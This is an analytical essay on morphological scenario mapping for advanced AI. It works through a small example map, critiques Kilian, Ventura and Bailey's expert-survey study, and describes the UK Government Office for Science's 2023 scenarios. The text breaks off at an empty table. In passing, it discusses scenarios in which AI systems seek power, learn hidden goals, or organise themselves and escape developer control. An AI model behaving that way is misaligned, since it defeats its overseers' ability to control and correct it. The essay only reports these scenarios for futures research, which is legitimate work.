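# Morphological mapping of advanced AI development scenarios

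## What a morphological map is and how one is built

A morphological map lays out many possible futures at once. An analyst picks several parameters, which are ways futures may differ, and gives each one a short list of values. For example, the speed of technical progress could be a parameter with the values slow and fast. Choosing one value for every parameter gives a configuration, which outlines a single future. The analyst lists every configuration, removes those whose values are inconsistent with each other, and writes scenarios for the rest. A scenario describes something that might happen so that people can test their plans against it.

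Several groups have made such maps for advanced AI, including Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, who surveyed experts; the UK Government Office for Science; the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, in *Advanced AI Possible Futures* (2025); and the research organisation Convergence Analysis. These groups face wide uncertainty about the pace of progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes plausible courses to 2030 that range from a plateau near current capabilities to dramatic acceleration. Nobody knows how many companies will lead, either, or whether governments will agree on limits.

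The astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky devised the method, general morphological analysis, at the California Institute of Technology in the late 1940s. Zwicky worked by hand, but Tom Ritchey, of the Swedish Morphological Society, has developed a computer-aided version since the mid-1990s. *Applications of General Morphological Analysis* (Álvarez and Ritchey, 2015) traces the method's later uses through some 80 published articles.

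A more familiar technique is to draw two uncertainties as crossed axes and write one story for each of the four quadrants. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, points out that this grid is itself a very small morphological model. Four quadrants are easy to remember, but they leave no room for a third uncertainty, which is why CFG chose the larger method. Johansen (2018), in *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis*, adds that defence planners limited to a handful of scenarios tend to focus on visible trends and likely developments, while wars are rare and extreme.

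### From parameters to scenarios

The analyst first chooses parameters. Each should be relevant to the decision at hand and as independent of the others as possible, because two parameters that always change together are effectively one. The analyst then chooses the values each parameter can take. Johansen says these must cover every possible case and should overlap as little as possible. Gaps leave some futures off the map, and overlaps make the same future appear in two places.

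Then the analyst counts. With k parameters, where parameter i has nᵢ values, the number of configurations is the product

n₁ × n₂ × … × nₖ

This grows quickly. Six parameters with four values each give 4,096 configurations, and nine give 262,144. Nobody can read through that many, so the analyst judges pairs of values instead, asking of each pair whether both could hold in the same future. The number of pairs is

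the sum of nᵢ × nⱼ over all pairs of parameters i < j

which comes to only 240 for the six parameters and 576 for the nine, as Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, shows.

In the cross-consistency assessment, the analyst judges whether each pair of values can coexist. Rejecting a pair eliminates every configuration that contains it. People may use causal arguments to judge a pair, but the mark in the cell records only whether the two values can coexist, not which one causes the other. Ritchey normally uses three marks, for pairs that fit, pairs that are possible but doubtful, and pairs that are impossible.

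Pairwise judging can miss inconsistencies, because three values can be compatible in pairs and still make no sense together. Analysts have to look for such triples separately, as CFG did.

There are often still too many remaining configurations to write up one by one, so the analyst groups similar ones and writes a scenario for each group. The scenarios add dates, events and their order, which the map does not include. A configuration describes a single point in time and doesn't show what came before it. For example, a configuration with "few leading developers" may describe a field that began with many.

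In practice, analysts go back and revise earlier steps. Ritchey calls the assessment a "garbage detector" because the first attempt usually exposes concepts that are too vague to judge. People who cannot agree whether two values are compatible may find that they meant different things by one of them. If two neighbouring values have the same marks against everything else, the analyst can merge them.

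### A small map of AI futures

Suppose an analyst picks four parameters:

- Takeoff: slow, fast
- Leading developers: one, few, many
- Weights: closed, open
- Governance: none, national, binding international

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), gives two definitions of its speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months to years, and slow if it takes decades to centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls it slow if economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. The two measures can differ when a laboratory makes rapid gains that it has not yet released, so "slow" alone in a table is ambiguous. Here, fast means less than a year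 of calendar time, and slow means anything longer.

Weights are numbers that a model learns in training and uses to turn inputs into outputs. (They are among what AI engineers call a model's "parameters", which are unrelated to the parameters of a map.) An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People with enough computing power can then run and alter it, in "unrestricted ways" according to the glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Such a model is not necessarily open source, a label that also covers things like training data, code and terms of use. On this map, "open" means that the weights of the most capable models are public.

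A leading developer is an organisation that can build the most capable models. Governance ranges from no rules, through national law only, to international limits that bind the countries concerned.

Maps of AI futures often also include alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues the goals its developers intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it more broadly, to include the intentions and values of users, communities or society as a whole. The *Singapore Consensus* uses the word for the activity of making AI behave as intended, which cannot be a parameter because a parameter has to be a state of the world. The small map leaves alignment out. Adding it with two values would double the number of configurations and add only 20 pairs.

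For the four parameters the counts are

configurations: 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 36

pairs: (2 × 3) + (2 × 2) + (2 × 3) + (3 × 2) + (3 × 3) + (2 × 3) = 37

Judging pairs saves work only on maps larger than this one. The analyst goes through the 37 pairs and rejects three.

The first combination to rule out is a single leading developer with open weights. If the best model is free to download, rivals can build on it and soon catch up. A critic could answer that the lead depends on chips and staff, which rivals can't download, so one company might publish every model and still be the only one able to build the next.

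The analyst also rejects the combination of open weights and binding international limits, since no authority can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. The concern about enforcement is fair, but a treaty might restrict the largest training runs and still allow developers to publish weights.

Finally, fast takeoff may be compatible with many developers. They may all go through takeoff together if they reach human-level AI within weeks of one another or copy each other's methods quickly. If they are more spread out, the first to reach human-level AI and improve on it within months should pull away from the rest.

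Each rejected pair occurs in six configurations, which makes 18. Three configurations contain two rejected pairs, however, and so come up twice in that sum. Two of them combine one developer, open weights and binding limits, with slow takeoff in one and fast in the other. The remaining one combines fast takeoff, many developers, open weights and binding limits. The analyst therefore removes 18 − 3 = 15 configurations and keeps 21. Before the cuts, every combination of developers and weights in this table had six configurations:

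| Leading developers | Closed weights | Open weights | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Few | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Many | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Total left | 15 | 6 | 21 |

Futures with open weights have fallen from 18 to 6, and those with closed weights only from 18 to 15. Three rules that each looked modest produced this imbalance, though the analyst never decided that open weights were unlikely.

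Each of these rules is open to dispute, and dropping any one of them changes the number of configurations that remain. The total is 26 without the rule on fast takeoff and many developers, 25 without the rule on a single developer, and 24 without the rule on international limits.

Ritchey warns against adding rules for indirect conflicts, such as a fourth rule here against fast takeoff with open weights. The argument for that rule would be that open weights produce many developers and fast takeoff excludes many developers. But this conflict depends on the number of developers, and the map's existing rules already account for it. A direct rule would also delete two configurations in which a few developers with open models go through a fast takeoff, and nobody has given a reason to exclude those.

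The 21 configurations kept are 58 per cent of the 36. Ritchey reports that most morphological fields keep between 1 and 10 per cent, but that models of the long-term future often keep far more, because distant developments are hard to exclude with confidence. So if a map of AI futures shrinks to a handful of configurations, its exclusions deserve a close look.

Grouping takes judgement too. A competition authority might sort the 21 by number of developers, into groups of 6, 10 and 5. A security agency might care more about weights and sort the same 21 into groups of 15 and 6. The two would get different scenarios from the same map.

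### Grounds for exclusion

Analysts reject combinations for three kinds of reason, and a reader who disagrees needs to know which one is at work.

Sometimes the definitions contradict each other. Ritchey gives an example from Swedish bomb shelter planning in the 1990s, where one value was to build only in the largest cities and another was to give everyone in the country the same quality of shelter, which no fact about the world could reconcile. Such contradictions usually make up a small share of exclusions, and they depend on wording. If "leading developer" meant an organisation with sole access to the best model, one leading developer with open weights would be a contradiction. With "able to build" in the definition, excluding that combination is a claim about how competition works, which evidence could overturn.

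Far more often, a combination is excluded on empirical grounds, because it seems impossible or highly improbable given what people know. Ritchey's example is a strategy of preventing earthquakes, which nobody can do yet. An empirical exclusion is only as reliable as the knowledge behind it, and knowledge about AI goes out of date quickly. All three rules on the small map are empirical.

An analyst may also drop a plausible combination because it is of no use to the scenarios' readers. A defence ministry might skip slow takeoff under binding international limits because it would not need to do anything new in that future. CFG lists irrelevance, along with inconsistency and implausibility, as a reason to discard scenarios. Ritchey's third category is instead normative. It covers combinations that are possible but unwise or unethical, such as giving fire brigades expensive equipment for chemical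 accidents without the training to use it. Excluding undesirable combinations makes sense when the map shows one's own options, but on a map of how the world may develop, it would remove the futures that most need a plan.

A configuration cut for relevance later looks like an impossible one unless somebody has written down why it was cut. Ritchey wants the reasons recorded during the session, because people soon forget or confuse them.

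A map assigns no probabilities unless someone adds them. According to Johansen, it shows only whether a configuration is consistent. On the small map, 13 of the 21 surviving configurations (62 per cent) have slow takeoff, but that share is not the probability of slow takeoff. It would drop to 58 per cent if the analyst split "few developers" into "two" and "three to five" and applied the same rules, even though nothing in the world had changed. Analysts do make one judgement of likelihood when they reject a pair as highly improbable, because this treats its chance as zero. Ritchey mentions that analysts who want probabilities can develop the map into a Bayesian network, in which the chance of each value depends on the values of connected parameters.

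### The Norwegian defence scenarios

CFG cites a precedent from Norwegian security planning. For a 2007 defence study, Johansen and a small group of experts made the Norwegian Chief of Defence a map meant to cover every external security challenge to the country. It had four parameters: the type of actor (four values), the actor's goal (four), the method (eight) and the means (six). That gives 768 configurations and 176 pairs of values. Twelve configurations remained, fewer than 2 per cent, and the group sorted them into six classes: strategic attack, limited attack, coercive diplomacy, terrorist attack, criminality and military peacetime operations.

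The group ruled out many configurations by rejecting one pairing, that of a state as the actor with military control over the whole of Norway as the method. The pairing is not contradictory, but the group reasoned that only Russia could have a motive, and that Russia lacked the capacity, given the forces it would have to assemble, the time this would take and the defence that Norway and NATO could put in place meanwhile. This also ruled out every configuration with regime change as the goal, because the group held that regime change requires full territorial control.

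The judgement may have been right, but the result is odd for a method that Johansen recommends for handling rare and extreme events. An estimate of one country's army at one time removed the most extreme event from the map. A planner who doubted the estimate could at least find the cell and change it. Johansen counts this audit trail among the method's main advantages and recommends testing how the outcome changes under different assessments.

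## Kilian, Ventura and Bailey: fourteen parameters rated by experts

Kyle Kilian's master's thesis grew into what seems to be the first large morphological model of advanced AI. As a graduate student, Kilian wrote on the page of an early survey, *Scenario Mapping*, that previous studies had not used the method for AI risk. He then developed the project with two co-authors from the National Intelligence University in the United States. *Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) sets out 14 parameters with more than 15 million configurations. The study was published in the journal *Futures* in August 2023.

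Kilian and colleagues asked experts how likely and how harmful each value was on its own. They then averaged the ratings for each pair of values and used an algorithm to sort the pairs by score. Most morphological analysts would instead judge at this stage which pairs of values can coexist, and most of the study's problems come from replacing that judgment with ratings of individual values.

### The parameters

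Kilian and colleagues compiled their list from conversations with specialists and the research literature, and sorted it into three classes. They call a value a "condition".

| Class | Parameter | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Technological transition | Capability | low; moderate; AI ecology; AGI |
| | Takeoff | slow; moderate uncontrolled; moderate competitive; fast |
| | Distribution | wide; multipolar; concentrated |
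| | Arrival of advanced AI | under 20 years; 20–40 years; over 40 years |
| | Accelerant | compute overhang; new insight; embodiment or new data |
| | Paradigm | current; new; hybrid |
| Social and technical setting | Race dynamics | cooperation; isolation; monopolisation; arms race |
| | Main class of risk | misuse; failures; structural |
| | Technical safety risk | goal alignment; power-seeking; inner alignment |
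| Control | Safety techniques | current ones suffice; new ones needed; custom ones for each system |
| | First developer | coalition of states; country; institution; individual |
| | Developer's region | US and Western Europe; Asia-Pacific; Africa or Latin America |
| | International governance | weak; moderate; strong |
| | Corporate safety governance | weaker; moderate; stronger |

With low capability, AI improves only marginally on its 2022 level. An AI ecology is a population of interacting systems that reach human or superhuman ability in many domains. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches humans in every domain. In a fast takeoff, AGI improves itself into superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. A moderate takeoff lasts from months to less than ten years and can be uncontrolled or competitive. An uncontrolled takeoff catches society by surprise, while in a competitive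 one governments and companies expect rapid change and pursue it.

Multipolar distribution means leading companies in several countries keep pace with one another. A compute overhang is a stock of computing power that a new algorithm can suddenly use far more efficiently. Embodiment gives an AI system a real or simulated body to learn from. In an inner alignment failure, a system trained towards one goal learns a different one, and its developers may not notice until the system acts on the goal it learned. Structural risks are gradual harms to society, such as people handing over more and more decisions to machines.

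Some of these parameters depend heavily on each other. Fast takeoff starts from AGI by definition, so choosing it partly determines the capability parameter. The value "failures" under the main class of risk includes the goal alignment problems that appear again under technical safety risk. A cross-consistency assessment would normally expose overlaps like these.

### The survey

Morphological analysis usually relies on a small group of experts. Kilian and colleagues thought advanced AI too controversial for one group to settle, so they surveyed widely. They approached universities and research groups with programmes on AI risk, AI companies with safety teams, and organisations that study existential risk. They also sought out machine learning researchers and recruited people at conferences and on online forums. Kilian posted a call for participants, *AI Alternative Futures*, on the forum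 LessWrong, where any reader could respond.

Kilian and colleagues received anonymous responses, 79 on likelihood and 42 on impact. They asked two questions about familiarity with AI safety and AI governance to separate experts from enthusiasts, but they report no separate ratings for the two groups. They acknowledge a strong Western bias in the sample.

Respondents to the likelihood form, *Instructions: Rank the Plausibility of Each Scenario Parameter*, rated each value on a five-step scale from very unlikely to very likely. The form gave two different sets of percentages for these steps. "Very unlikely" meant 5 to 20 per cent in the introduction but 0 to 10 per cent later, and the top of the "likely" band was 80 per cent in the introduction but 90 per cent later. Kilian also asked respondents to assume that AI could reach "radically transformative abilities this century", so their ratings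 of arrival dates leave out most of the doubt about whether such AI will arrive at all.

On the impact form, *Instructions: Rank each condition*, respondents judged how much each value would increase or decrease stability, safety or security. If all the values of a parameter looked bad, respondents were to rank them from least bad to worst. An impact score is therefore partly relative to the other values of the same parameter. Respondents judged fast takeoff against slower takeoffs, and power-seeking against two other alignment problems, so comparing the two scores directly means little. The later calculations nevertheless average impact scores across parameters.

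The forms also contained errors. In the likelihood form, the description of "over 40 years" gave a date before 2040, the same as for "under 20 years". The answer row had the right label, so most people probably rated what Kilian intended. The impact form used different later periods, "20 to 50" and "over 50" years, so the likelihood and impact scores for these periods refer to slightly different ranges.

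### What respondents expected in 2022

The table gives some of the average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1. A high impact score means more harm or disruption.

| Parameter | Value | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff | Fast | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| | Moderate uncontrolled | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| | Moderate competitive | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| | Slow | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Distribution | Concentrated | 0.75 | 0.38 |
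| | Multipolar | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| | Wide | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Arrival | Under 20 years | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| | 20–40 years | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| | Over 40 years | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Capability | AGI | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Technical safety risk | Power-seeking | 0.84 | 0.65 |

These likelihoods are not probabilities. The three arrival periods cover every possible date, so their probabilities could total at most 1, but their ratings total 1.51. The four takeoff ratings total 1.88. Kilian told respondents that many values overlap "and are not mutually exclusive", and asked them to think in terms of plausibility. This is reasonable in a survey, but it conflicts with the rule that a configuration has exactly one value for each parameter.

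Kilian and colleagues put most weight on the low likelihood ratings for fast takeoff and concentrated distribution. Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had described a single system that improves itself very quickly and escapes control. Kilian and colleagues took the low ratings as a sign that researchers were moving away from that scenario and towards one with many actors and rapid but continuous progress. The evidence for this shift is weak. Fast takeoff scored only 0.10 below the two moderate takeoffs, and the survey had no earlier round to compare with.

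Kilian, Ventura and Bailey had not expected power-seeking to score so high on likelihood. They connect the result with a 2019 OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AI agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated world. The agents learned to hoard objects and build shelters without being instructed to. The experiment shows agents acquiring resources in a game, but it does not show a system resisting its developers.

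The ratings reflect opinion in 2022. Kilian and colleagues posted the first version of the study on 6 November that year, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. People have since come to expect advanced AI sooner, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes dramatic acceleration by 2030 as plausible. Few people would now rate arrival within 20 years below arrival in more than 40. AI systems are also far more capable than they were in 2022, so the value "low" for capability no longer describes a possible future. Removing it eliminates a quarter of the map's configurations (3,779,136).

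Concern about competition has been more persistent. Respondents in 2022 rated an AI arms race high for both likelihood and impact. Experts in a newer survey, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, placed competitive dynamics among the most severe risks, along with dangerous capabilities and weaponisation. The two results are consistent, although competitive dynamics is a broader category than a government-led arms race.

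### Averaging the pairs

For every pair of values, Kilian and colleagues averaged the two impact scores and the two likelihood scores. If a and b are values of different parameters,

impact of the pair = (impact of a + impact of b) / 2

likelihood of the pair = (likelihood of a + likelihood of b) / 2

They give AGI with competitive takeoff as an example. AGI scored 0.74 for impact and 0.51 for likelihood, and competitive takeoff scored 0.50 and 0.55. The averages are 0.62 for impact and 0.53 for likelihood, though the impact is given as 0.6 in the text.

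The likelihood of 0.53 cannot be the chance that both happen. If the ratings were probabilities, that chance could be at most 0.51, the lower of the two. It would be about 0.28 (0.51 × 0.55) if the two were independent.

Averaging causes a bigger problem when the two values contradict each other. Low capability means that AI barely improves on the systems of 2022, and fast takeoff means that it becomes superintelligent within days. No future can contain both, so an analyst would reject the pair. Averaging still gives it an impact and a likelihood, and neither number shows the contradiction.

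Slow takeoff with arrival in under 20 years is another example. In a slow takeoff, powerful capabilities take decades or longer to develop, which is hard to reconcile with advanced AI before 2042. The pair averages 0.49 for impact and 0.38 for likelihood. Slow takeoff with concentrated distribution has similar averages, 0.48 and 0.36, even though these two conditions are compatible, since a single laboratory could make slow progress.

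Averaging cannot tell these cases apart because it uses only the score each value received on its own, and no respondent rated pairs of values. More respondents or a better scale would have made the individual scores more reliable but would not have shown which values fit together.

### The missing consistency check

Kilian and colleagues describe a cross-consistency assessment as one of their steps and report that 1,120 pairs remained after it.

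Their headline figure is 15,116,544, which they call "scenario pairs". Four of the parameters have four values and ten have three, so the figure comes from

4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 256 × 59,049 = 15,116,544

This is the number of full configurations, each with 14 values. It implies (4 × 4) + (10 × 3) = 46 values in total, which matches the survey worksheet, but the text mostly gives 47 and sometimes 42.

The pair-counting formula in the previous section gives 981 pairs for 46 values under these 14 parameters. Kilian and colleagues therefore kept more pairs than the map contains. A 47th value would not explain the excess, because 47 values make only 1,081 pairs even counting pairs within the same parameter.

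The extra pairs probably come from a fifteenth question. Both forms also asked about three speculative routes to superintelligence:

- the internet becoming an intelligence in its own right
- networks of connected devices acting as independent agents
- many narrow AI systems merging into one

Kilian and colleagues define these three values in their appendix, and superintelligence values also appear in their network results. Pairing each of the three with the other 46 adds 138 pairs, for a total of 1,119, which is one fewer than the number they kept.

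So the assessment seems to have removed few or no pairs for being incoherent. Kilian and colleagues publish no list of rejected pairs, so this is an inference, but their description of the step supports it. Their only example of an inconsistent pair is a "duplicative" one, in which a parameter is paired with itself. Morphological analysts always leave out such cells before judging any pairs.

Checking each pair of values for consistency would have quickly reduced the number of configurations. Rejecting the combination of low capability and fast takeoff, for example, removes one configuration in sixteen, or 944,784. Judging all 981 pairs would have been a lot of work, though less than twice the 576 judgements in Ritchey's nine-parameter example. In the call for participants, Kilian planned to assess the consistency of each pair and perhaps interview experts afterwards. Replying to a comment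 there, Kilian wrote that such a project was hard to do in six months.

### What the correlations show

Kilian and colleagues looked for relationships between values in another way, by calculating correlations between the ratings. A correlation coefficient of 1 means that two sets of ratings rise and fall in step, −1 means that one falls as the other rises, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

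Kilian, Ventura and Bailey first correlated whole parameters, averaging the scores of each parameter's values. The highest correlation was 0.994, between the main class of risk and technical safety risk. Race dynamics and the type of developer had a correlation of 0.993. The lowest was −0.9, between accelerants and international governance. They treat the coefficients as signs of interdependence, meaning that a change in one part of the AI system might alter another.

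But the data are ratings, so a correlation describes the people who gave them. If respondents who expect AGI soon also expect an arms race, they may believe that one causes the other, or they may have read the same books. Some people also tick "likely" more readily than others, which raises all their ratings together.

Averaging within a parameter makes that last explanation more plausible. A respondent who rates fast takeoff 0.9 and slow takeoff 0.1 gets the same average for the two as someone who rates them the other way round. The average shows how high each person's ratings are overall, but not which takeoff they expect. Coefficients of 0.99 could easily arise this way. This is hard to test because Kilian and colleagues do not report how many data points each coefficient is based on.

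The correlations between individual values are more informative, but they still cannot replace a consistency check. For example, fast takeoff has a strong negative correlation with arrival in over 40 years, so people who find one likely tend to find the other unlikely. Yet the two are compatible, since a takeoff lasting a few hours could begin in 2070.

Kilian and colleagues then drew a network in which each value is a point and lines connect strongly correlated values. They ran a community detection algorithm on it, which starts with small groups and repeatedly merges the pair that most increases the share of lines within groups, compared with what chance would produce. The algorithm stops when no merger would improve this measure.

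It found two communities. One includes arrival in under 20 years, fast takeoff, concentrated distribution, the current paradigm, an arms race and weak international governance. The other includes arrival in over 40 years, multipolar distribution, new and hybrid paradigms, cooperation and strong international governance.

The two communities look like two outlooks that were common among people who thought about AI risk in 2022. One was that AGI would come soon, from existing methods, in a hostile world, and the other was that it would come late and give institutions time to prepare. Neither community is a possible future, because a configuration allows only one value of each parameter, while the first community contains both fast and moderate takeoff and the second contains both moderate and strong governance.

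This may be the study's most useful result for scenario writers. Probably few respondents had thought through combinations that cross the two outlooks, such as fast takeoff with strong international governance. Kilian had hoped to find unfamiliar combinations, and the communities indicate where to look.

### From clusters to four scenarios

Kilian and colleagues derived the scenarios by grouping the averaged pairs with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. Each pair is a point on a chart, with impact on one axis and likelihood on the other. The user chooses the number of groups, and the algorithm places that many centres on the chart. It assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing.

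K-means groups pairs with similar scores, whatever their content. Slow takeoff paired with concentrated distribution is at almost the same point on the chart as slow takeoff paired with arrival in under 20 years, so k-means would very likely group them together, even though the second pair makes little sense. Ritchey and Johansen also group configurations, but only after removing the incoherent ones.

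Kilian and colleagues set the number of groups themselves. They kept it to four so that they could describe each group in depth, and they mention that up to ten would have been possible. They then matched each value to the group where it scored highest and wrote a narrative of the future for each group.

**Balancing Act** has the lowest impact. Countries turn inward after the COVID-19 pandemic, technology companies lose their lead in innovation, and AI capability stays low. The main danger is misuse, especially cyber-attacks. A person or small group eventually finds a new route to advanced AI, perhaps through quantum machine learning, but it arrives only after about 2062. Kilian and colleagues consider this the preferable future. The eventual arrival of advanced AI is hard to reconcile with their definition of low capability, in which AI never gets far beyond the systems of 2022.

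**Accelerating Change** is closer to what they saw around them. Technology companies consolidate control over whole industries and gain power at the expense of states. Advanced AI arrives in the West between about 2042 and 2062, and society changes faster than its institutions can keep up. The scenario's takeoff is uncontrolled in a summary list of the scenarios but competitive in the full description. These are separate values on the map, distinguished by whether anyone saw the change coming.

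Kilian and colleagues point out that the scenario also has features rarely found in similar ones. Embodiment drives progress, and safety standards and governance improve despite the rivalry between blocs of countries. Here the clustering did produce a combination that they might not have thought of, but they did not check whether its parts were compatible.

In **Shadow Intelligent Networks**, general intelligence emerges from machines communicating across networks. The scenario builds on Eric Drexler's model, in which many specialised AI services together do what people usually imagine a single AGI doing. The main danger is that communities of agents organise themselves and escape control. Advanced AI again arrives between about 2042 and 2062.

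Kilian and colleagues support this scenario with the likelihood of an AI ecology, which at 0.66 was the highest of the four capability values. But the likelihood form had an option called "high narrow", meaning AI that equals or surpasses humans at most tasks but only within specific domains. A respondent could rate that very likely and still doubt that networks of agents will organise themselves. In the narrative, the systems are also low in capability, although the definition of an AI ecology includes superhuman ability. The technology's distribution is both wide and multipolar, which are separate values of one parameter.

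In **Emergence**, the extreme case, advanced AI arrives before 2042 in East or South Asia during an arms race. The current paradigm keeps improving until a compute overhang sets off a fast takeoff. Governments treat AI as a strategic asset and nationalise some companies, and the most capable systems stay inside secret or tightly controlled programmes. The main dangers are power-seeking and inner misalignment. Kilian and colleagues judge this the least likely of the four scenarios and the one with the gravest consequences.

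Kilian and colleagues were right to keep Emergence. They scored likelihood and impact separately, so they could keep an unlikely future because so much was at stake. The Norwegian defence planners, by contrast, removed an invasion of the whole country from their map because they judged it too improbable.

They exaggerate when they write that the four scenarios "span the universe of plausible futures". Fast takeoff appears only in Emergence, where it comes with an arms race, concentrated distribution and early arrival. No scenario describes a fast takeoff under international cooperation, although 944,784 of the configurations combine the two. Because several parameters change at once from one scenario to the next, readers also can't tell how much of the danger in Emergence comes from the speed of takeoff and how much from the arms race.

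### The case for exploration

Kilian was open about the survey's problems. The call for participants described the impact questions as "especially vague and hard to judge". In a comment, Kilian called the survey "rather ambiguous" and joked about earning a doctorate in "what NOT to do with surveys". Kilian and colleagues suggest that fewer people completed the impact questions because these questions required speculation and value judgements, which may come less easily to scientists than to policy analysts.

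Kilian and colleagues' main defence is that their work was exploratory. They told respondents on the likelihood form that the project was "not about prediction or forecast, nor statistics". They consider technological systems too complex to predict, and wanted to outline what could happen so that leaders could prepare. The ratings also had a practical purpose. Kilian explained in another comment that without them the method would produce "tens of millions of options".

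The defence answers some of the criticism. A score of 0.45 for fast takeoff does not need to be a good forecast if it only helps to sort material for stories. For the same reason, a biased sample does less harm here than in an opinion poll. But Kilian and colleagues sometimes go beyond this use, comparing their arrival ratings with earlier forecasts and treating the low scores for fast takeoff as evidence that opinion in the field was changing.

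Exploration needs a consistency check more than forecasting does. A planner who tests a strategy against an impossible scenario may spend money preparing for something that cannot happen, while a forecaster who gives that scenario a low probability makes only a small error. Sorting by score reduced the millions of options to a few groups, but those groups still mixed incoherent combinations with coherent ones.

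The parameters and their definitions are still usable. Other analysts could update them, drop low capability and judge the remaining pairs without running a new survey.

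## The UK government's 2023 map: from 32 combinations to five scenarios

The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) judged which pairs of values could coexist, a step that Kilian and colleagues seem to have missed. It kept the task manageable by using only five parameters with two values each, which give 32 configurations and 40 pairs.

GO-Science worked fast because the UK was about to host an international AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Short versions of the scenarios appeared that October in the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023). This was an annex to *Frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper for the summit from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The full account, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), is dated January 2024, but DSIT did not add it to the same web page until April 2025.

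GO-Science describes the method as a hybrid of expert workshops and general morphological analysis. More than 70 people from universities, companies and government departments contributed, in workshops or as reviewers. GO-Science names 29 outside experts, six of them from Google DeepMind. It warns that the hurried process may have missed some evidence or perspectives.

### Five axes

GO-Science first looked for "critical uncertainties", factors that are very important to the future of AI and very hard to predict. It drew up an initial list of 27 from desk research and workshops, then grouped them into five parameters. (The published table has 29 entries, and GO-Science does not explain the difference.) For each parameter, it then described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which form the ends of an axis.

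| Parameter | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | **Lower:** gradual improvement; systems only respond to requests, under human oversight, and cannot improve themselves | **Higher:** an early form of AGI that acts without human input, including in the physical world, sets its own goals and improves itself |
| Ownership, access and constraints | **Controlled:** large companies own most models and control how people reach them; each model needs heavy investment and computing power; data and chips are scarce | **Open:** more start-ups and open-source developers; more people run models on their own machines; models are cheaper to build; data and chips are plentiful |
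| Safety | **More safe:** safety measures keep pace with AI; people can interpret how models work; models reflect widely accepted values; critical systems use AI only where its safeguards are reliable | **Less safe:** safety work falls behind; companies deploy systems before fully evaluating them; models are harder to interpret and can be biased or harmful; some critical systems use AI despite the risk |
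| Level and distribution of use | **Higher:** AI is part of many daily activities; businesses disclose it; government and businesses consult the public, who feel positive about AI | **Lower:** AI plays a smaller part in daily life; businesses are opaque about it; nobody consults the public, who feel negative about AI |
| Geopolitical context | **Higher cooperation:** countries share resources and align their regulations; there is less conflict and less disruption to supply chains | **Lower cooperation:** countries withhold resources and regulate in different directions; there is more conflict and more disruption |

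GO-Science concedes that two values per parameter are "unrealistically binary". The team accepted this to keep the number of scenarios manageable, and restored detail when writing the narratives.

GO-Science treats superintelligence as one of ten "wildcards", radical developments that it considers possible but unlikely by 2030, and does not include takeoff as a parameter. Another wildcard is a security breach that makes a leading company's models available to everyone. Policymakers can add a wildcard to any scenario as a shock and test whether their plans would still work.

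The lower end of the capability axis, where the most advanced systems in 2030 only respond to requests, is no longer possible. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which updates the map, reports that by February 2026 the best models could succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a person 12 hours.

### From 32 configurations to five

GO-Science used morphological analysis and "impact mapping" to test each end of every axis against both ends of every other axis, and eliminated combinations that seemed especially implausible or incoherent. It doesn't explain what the impact mapping involved, and its glossary defines the term as a way of choosing features for a product.

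Experts voted on the thirteen remaining configurations, and the vote helped GO-Science choose five that it considered diverse and interesting enough. GO-Science does not publish the vote results or the eight configurations it did not choose.

It also does not publish a list of rejected pairs. Rejecting one pair removes eight of the 32 configurations, and no set of three rejections leaves exactly 13, so if the team worked only by rejecting pairs, it rejected at least four.

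The reasoning that GO-Science does publish concerns pairs that fit together well. For each end of each axis, it lists the values that experts found most strongly coherent with it. The lists cover 14 of the 40 pairs:

| Pair | Reason given |
|---|---|
| Lower capability, open access | If progress slows, open-source developers catch up with the big laboratories |
| Lower capability, less safe | Misuse can still grow, especially if there are many different systems to regulate |
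| Higher capability, controlled access | Big companies have probably driven the progress, with large amounts of data and computing power |
| Higher capability, less safe | Safety work and regulation tend to lag behind capability |
| Higher capability, lower cooperation | Very capable systems could start an arms race |
| Controlled access, higher use | Big companies are better at getting the public to adopt a technology |
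| Controlled access, higher cooperation | Countries find it hard to cooperate on systems that nobody controls |
| Open access, less safe | Criminals can misuse open systems more easily, and authorities struggle to monitor them |
| Open access, lower use | Misuse of open systems may turn the public against AI |
| More safe, higher use | People and businesses use what they consider safe |
| Less safe, lower use | People and businesses are unlikely to trust unsafe systems |
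| More safe, higher cooperation | Safety is easier to assure if countries agree on safety processes |
| Less safe, lower cooperation | Both are present today and may be related |
| Higher use, higher cooperation | Cooperation helps to prevent large-scale misuse and builds trust |

These are all empirical claims, and some are weak. The experts linked poor safety to both higher and lower capability, so their judgments give little basis for predicting how safe AI will be from how capable it becomes. The argument for combining poor safety with low cooperation is little more than an observation about 2023.

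### The five scenarios

GO-Science scores each final scenario from 1 to 5 on every axis. The words in brackets name the end of the axis that each score is closer to.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
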